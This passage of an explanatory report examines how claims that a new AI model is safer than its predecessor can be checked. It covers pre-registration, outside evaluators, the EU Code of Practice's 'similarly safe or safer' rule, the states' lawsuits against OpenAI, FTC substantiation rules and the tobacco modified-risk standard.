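In **pre-registration**, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results, which makes it harder to change the comparator or the measure of success afterwards. OpenAI registered two comparisons for its deployment simulation, one with the no-change forecast and one with its usual tests. The first failed and the second passed narrowly (p = 0.047). Without registration, OpenAI could have left out the first and presented the second as the only comparison it had planned.

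Pre-registration does little if the company registers an easy test, or if the plan allows more than one analysis. Fang and colleagues registered their research questions and hypotheses for the ChatGPT trial, but that did not settle which of their two conflicting analyses of voice chatbots belonged in the abstract.

Sharing data reduces the power of whoever holds the records and helps to catch ordinary mistakes. In Slingshot's tests of how often models encourage users to continue, the paper compares 1,000 answers from Ash with 1,000 from GPT-5.2 on each of three subjects. It reports chi-squared statistics of 2,065, 2,219 and 2,494, but chi-squared can't exceed 2,000 for a comparison of that size, so the stated counts or the statistics must be wrong. This hardly affects the conclusion because the difference between the models is so large, but only the original data would show what went wrong.

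Conversations about suicide are too private to publish, even without names. A developer could instead let approved researchers analyse them on its own computers and leave with only the totals. This would be a real check only if the researchers drew their own sample and ran their own grader.

Letting outsiders choose the tests addresses biased prompts and convenient comparison models. OpenAI says that the outside teams it invites to test new models apply their own methods. But this helps little without enough access to the models. Apollo had to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor. Outsiders should be able to choose the older model as well as the prompts, and to run both models under the same conditions.

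Pooled funding would reduce the influence of whoever pays. Several developers would contribute to a common fund, and an independent board would choose the evaluators, so an evaluator that published unfavorable results about one company would not lose its income.

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its assessment, while nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

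METR can afford to do without payments from developers because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Smaller groups may not be able to. There is also a case for charging developers. The research nonprofit FAR.AI charges them to avoid subsidising private companies, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. A common fund would let evaluators charge for their work without depending on any one customer.

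None of these four safeguards stops a company from blocking publication. Suppose ten groups test a new model that is no safer than the old one, and by chance five find it safer and five find it less safe. If the developer blocks four of the unfavourable reports, readers will see five favourable studies and one unfavourable, even though every published figure is correct. The remedy is for evaluators to secure the right to publish before the work begins, as METR has at Anthropic, and for there to be a public list of every assessment the developer has commissioned.

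## What laws and safety frameworks make of a claim to be safer

Under European rules, a developer may not need outside evaluators if it can show that its new model is at least as safe as an older one. In the United States, eight states are suing OpenAI, partly over what it told the public about safety.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

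Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories to the full code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with an older one separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. The new model qualifies for a given risk if:

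1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the older model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

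These benchmarks measure capability, so a lower score counts in the new model's favour. A flagship model that behaves better than its predecessor but is also more capable would normally fail this test. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol would not be enough for Astra to qualify. The category better suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must also meet three conditions. Either it was on the market before the chapter was published on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report. The developer must know enough about the model, which is assumed under the Code if the developer built it. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

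A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code. This matters less over time, because a new model qualifies only if it is no more capable than the reference, and today's leading models are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

A model that qualifies has lighter duties:

| | Normal duty | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
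| Tests before release | By the developer and, if it can find qualified ones, independent evaluators | By the developer only |
| Evaluators' access after release | Free access, including to the chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Report to the AI Office | For the most capable models, an update at least every six months | No six-monthly update, if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
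| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. But it doesn't have to publish the comparison or have an independent evaluator test it, so the AI Office may be the only outside check. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

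The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026. Some concerned independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into company policy, though METR does not present it as an ideal. The August version lists "lighter-touch evaluations" among the things a developer may do for a similarly safe model. In November, METR moved them to the list of things the developer must still do, and added a provision allowing the developer to be less transparent with the public.

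A claim that a model is safer depends heavily on what the developer considers a "negligible" error or a "minor" gain. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

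### How one error can pass down a series of models

It is unclear whether a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next model. The requirement that a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment suggests that it can't, because a similarly safe model skips part of that assessment. But Samwald and colleagues do not expressly rule this out, and a developer could argue that its model completed every step that applied to it.

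Suppose that regulators accept this argument. Outside evaluators have fully tested model A, which scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. The developer treats differences of 1 point as negligible. Model B could score 70, but the developer's quick test fails to bring out its full ability and shows a tie with A. The developer then improves the test and uses it for the next two models:

| Model | True score | Compared with | Measured difference | True difference from A |
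|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Full assessment | – | – |
| B | 70 | A | 0 | +10 |
| C | 71 | B | +1 | +11 |
| D | 72 | C | +1 | +12 |

Only the comparison of B with A is wrong. The later comparisons are accurate, but they show only that C and D are about as capable as B, so none of the three models gets outside testing. The developer would discover its mistake if it ran the improved test on A too.

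Small gains can also add up even when no comparison contains an error. If each of ten successive releases after A gains 1 point over the one before, the last is 10 points above A, although no single comparison shows more than a negligible difference.

The more comparisons a model's status depends on, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. If each comparison has a probability e of missing a material increase in risk, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in k comparisons is:

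1 − (1 − e)^k

If e is 5%, the chance of at least one error is 23% over five comparisons in a row and 40% over ten. If the developer compared the tenth model directly with A, the chance of an error would be 5%.

When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. It must act sooner if it finds that a model's risks are unacceptable. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer could release two more models in that time. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders fully tested.

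A similar drift can occur between companies. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) have safety frameworks under which they may weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. This is often sensible, because a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if companies keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other, the total risk can rise a lot even though each release adds little.

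### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

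The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms kids* (2026) reports that they also want damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until there are more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

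OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect. He said the company had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. Mint also reports that OpenAI wants to work with the states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry.

The states mainly object to the claim that ChatGPT is safe, so evidence that it is safer than before would not fully answer them. But whether it is safer than before could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change. Arab News notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The week before the states sued, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

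The allegations remain unproven in court. A search for news up to December 4, 2026 found no ruling in any of the eight cases. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that each attorney general sued in a court of their own state, so the outcomes could differ.

### What evidence an advertiser needs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In a 1984 policy statement, it said that the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts consider reasonable. For claims about health or safety, the FTC generally expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified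 people have carried out objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept.

An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of proof must have at least that proof. When OpenAI cited internal evaluations for its 82% figure about GPT-4, for example, it needed evaluations that supported the figure. An advertiser is also responsible for what reasonable consumers take a claim to mean. If they understood the figure as a promise about everyday use, tests on deliberately difficult prompts might not be enough to support it. A vague statement that a model is "safer" is harder to challenge, because courts may treat it as ordinary sales talk.

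In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to an AI product when it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its developers had trained it on academic writing.

Many state consumer protection laws follow the FTC's approach, but what an attorney general has to prove varies from state to state.

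### "Light" cigarettes and the modified-risk standard

US tobacco law has a stricter rule for claims that one product is less harmful than another. Congress introduced it after decades of misleading claims about "light" cigarettes.

In 1967, the FTC began to measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Manufacturers lowered the machine's readings by putting tiny holes in the filters so that air diluted the smoke. They sold many of these cigarettes as "light". But to get their usual amount of nicotine, smokers took bigger and more frequent puffs, and often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. They could therefore inhale about as much tar from a light cigarette as from a regular one.

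The average tar yield of cigarettes, as measured by machine, fell by about two thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in cigarette design had substantially reduced disease. Many smokers had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting, so the claim that these were safer may itself have done harm. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the machine test in 2008.

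In 2009, Congress banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" on tobacco products unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. A company must now get an order from the FDA before it claims that a product is less harmful or exposes users to less of a harmful substance. The law separates the two kinds of claim:

| | "Lower risk of disease" | "Lower exposure to a substance" |
|---|---|---|
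| What the company must show | The product significantly reduces harm and disease among individual users, as they actually use it | Exposure falls substantially, and later studies are reasonably likely to show less disease |
| Effect on everyone else | It benefits the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco | The FDA expects it to benefit the whole population |
| What consumers understand | Advertising must let the public understand the claim in context | Tests must show that the claim doesn't mislead people into thinking the product is less harmful |
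| Follow-up | The company monitors the effects and reports every year | The same, and the order lasts at most five years before renewal |

The exposure route is for cases where a company can't yet get evidence on disease without long-term studies. The FDA used it in 2020 for IQOS, a device that heats tobacco, after finding too little evidence for a claim of lower risk. In 2019, it had allowed General Snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, to advertise that it carries a lower risk of lung cancer and several other diseases than cigarettes do.

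The FDA also considers whether a claim would lead smokers to switch when they would otherwise have quit, or persuade non-users to start. It can require a company to compare its product with one representative of the market, such as the average of the top three brands, and to state the size of the reduction. This prevents a company from making its product look good by comparing it with an unusually harmful one.

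Under similar rules, OpenAI could have announced its 65 to 80% fall in undesired answers as a claim about exposure. It would have had to test whether readers wrongly took the claim to mean less suicide or psychosis, and then study what happened to users.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. Not smoking is safer than smoking any cigarette, but using a chatbot can be safer than not using one, because it may encourage someone to see a doctor. A regulator would have to count such benefits, as well as the harm a chatbot causes by refusing to help. AI can also harm people in many more ways than smoking can, including through misuse by criminals, so no single measure could serve the purpose that disease does in the tobacco law.

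The FDA also took about five years to approve the claim for General Snus, and most AI models would be obsolete before a review that long was finished. A regulator could instead approve a method for comparing models once and let developers apply it to each release, provided they kept checking its results against outcomes.

In 2006, a US federal court found that tobacco companies had promoted light cigarettes as less harmful, knowing they were not, to keep people smoking. No court has made a comparable finding about an AI developer's claim that its new model is safer.
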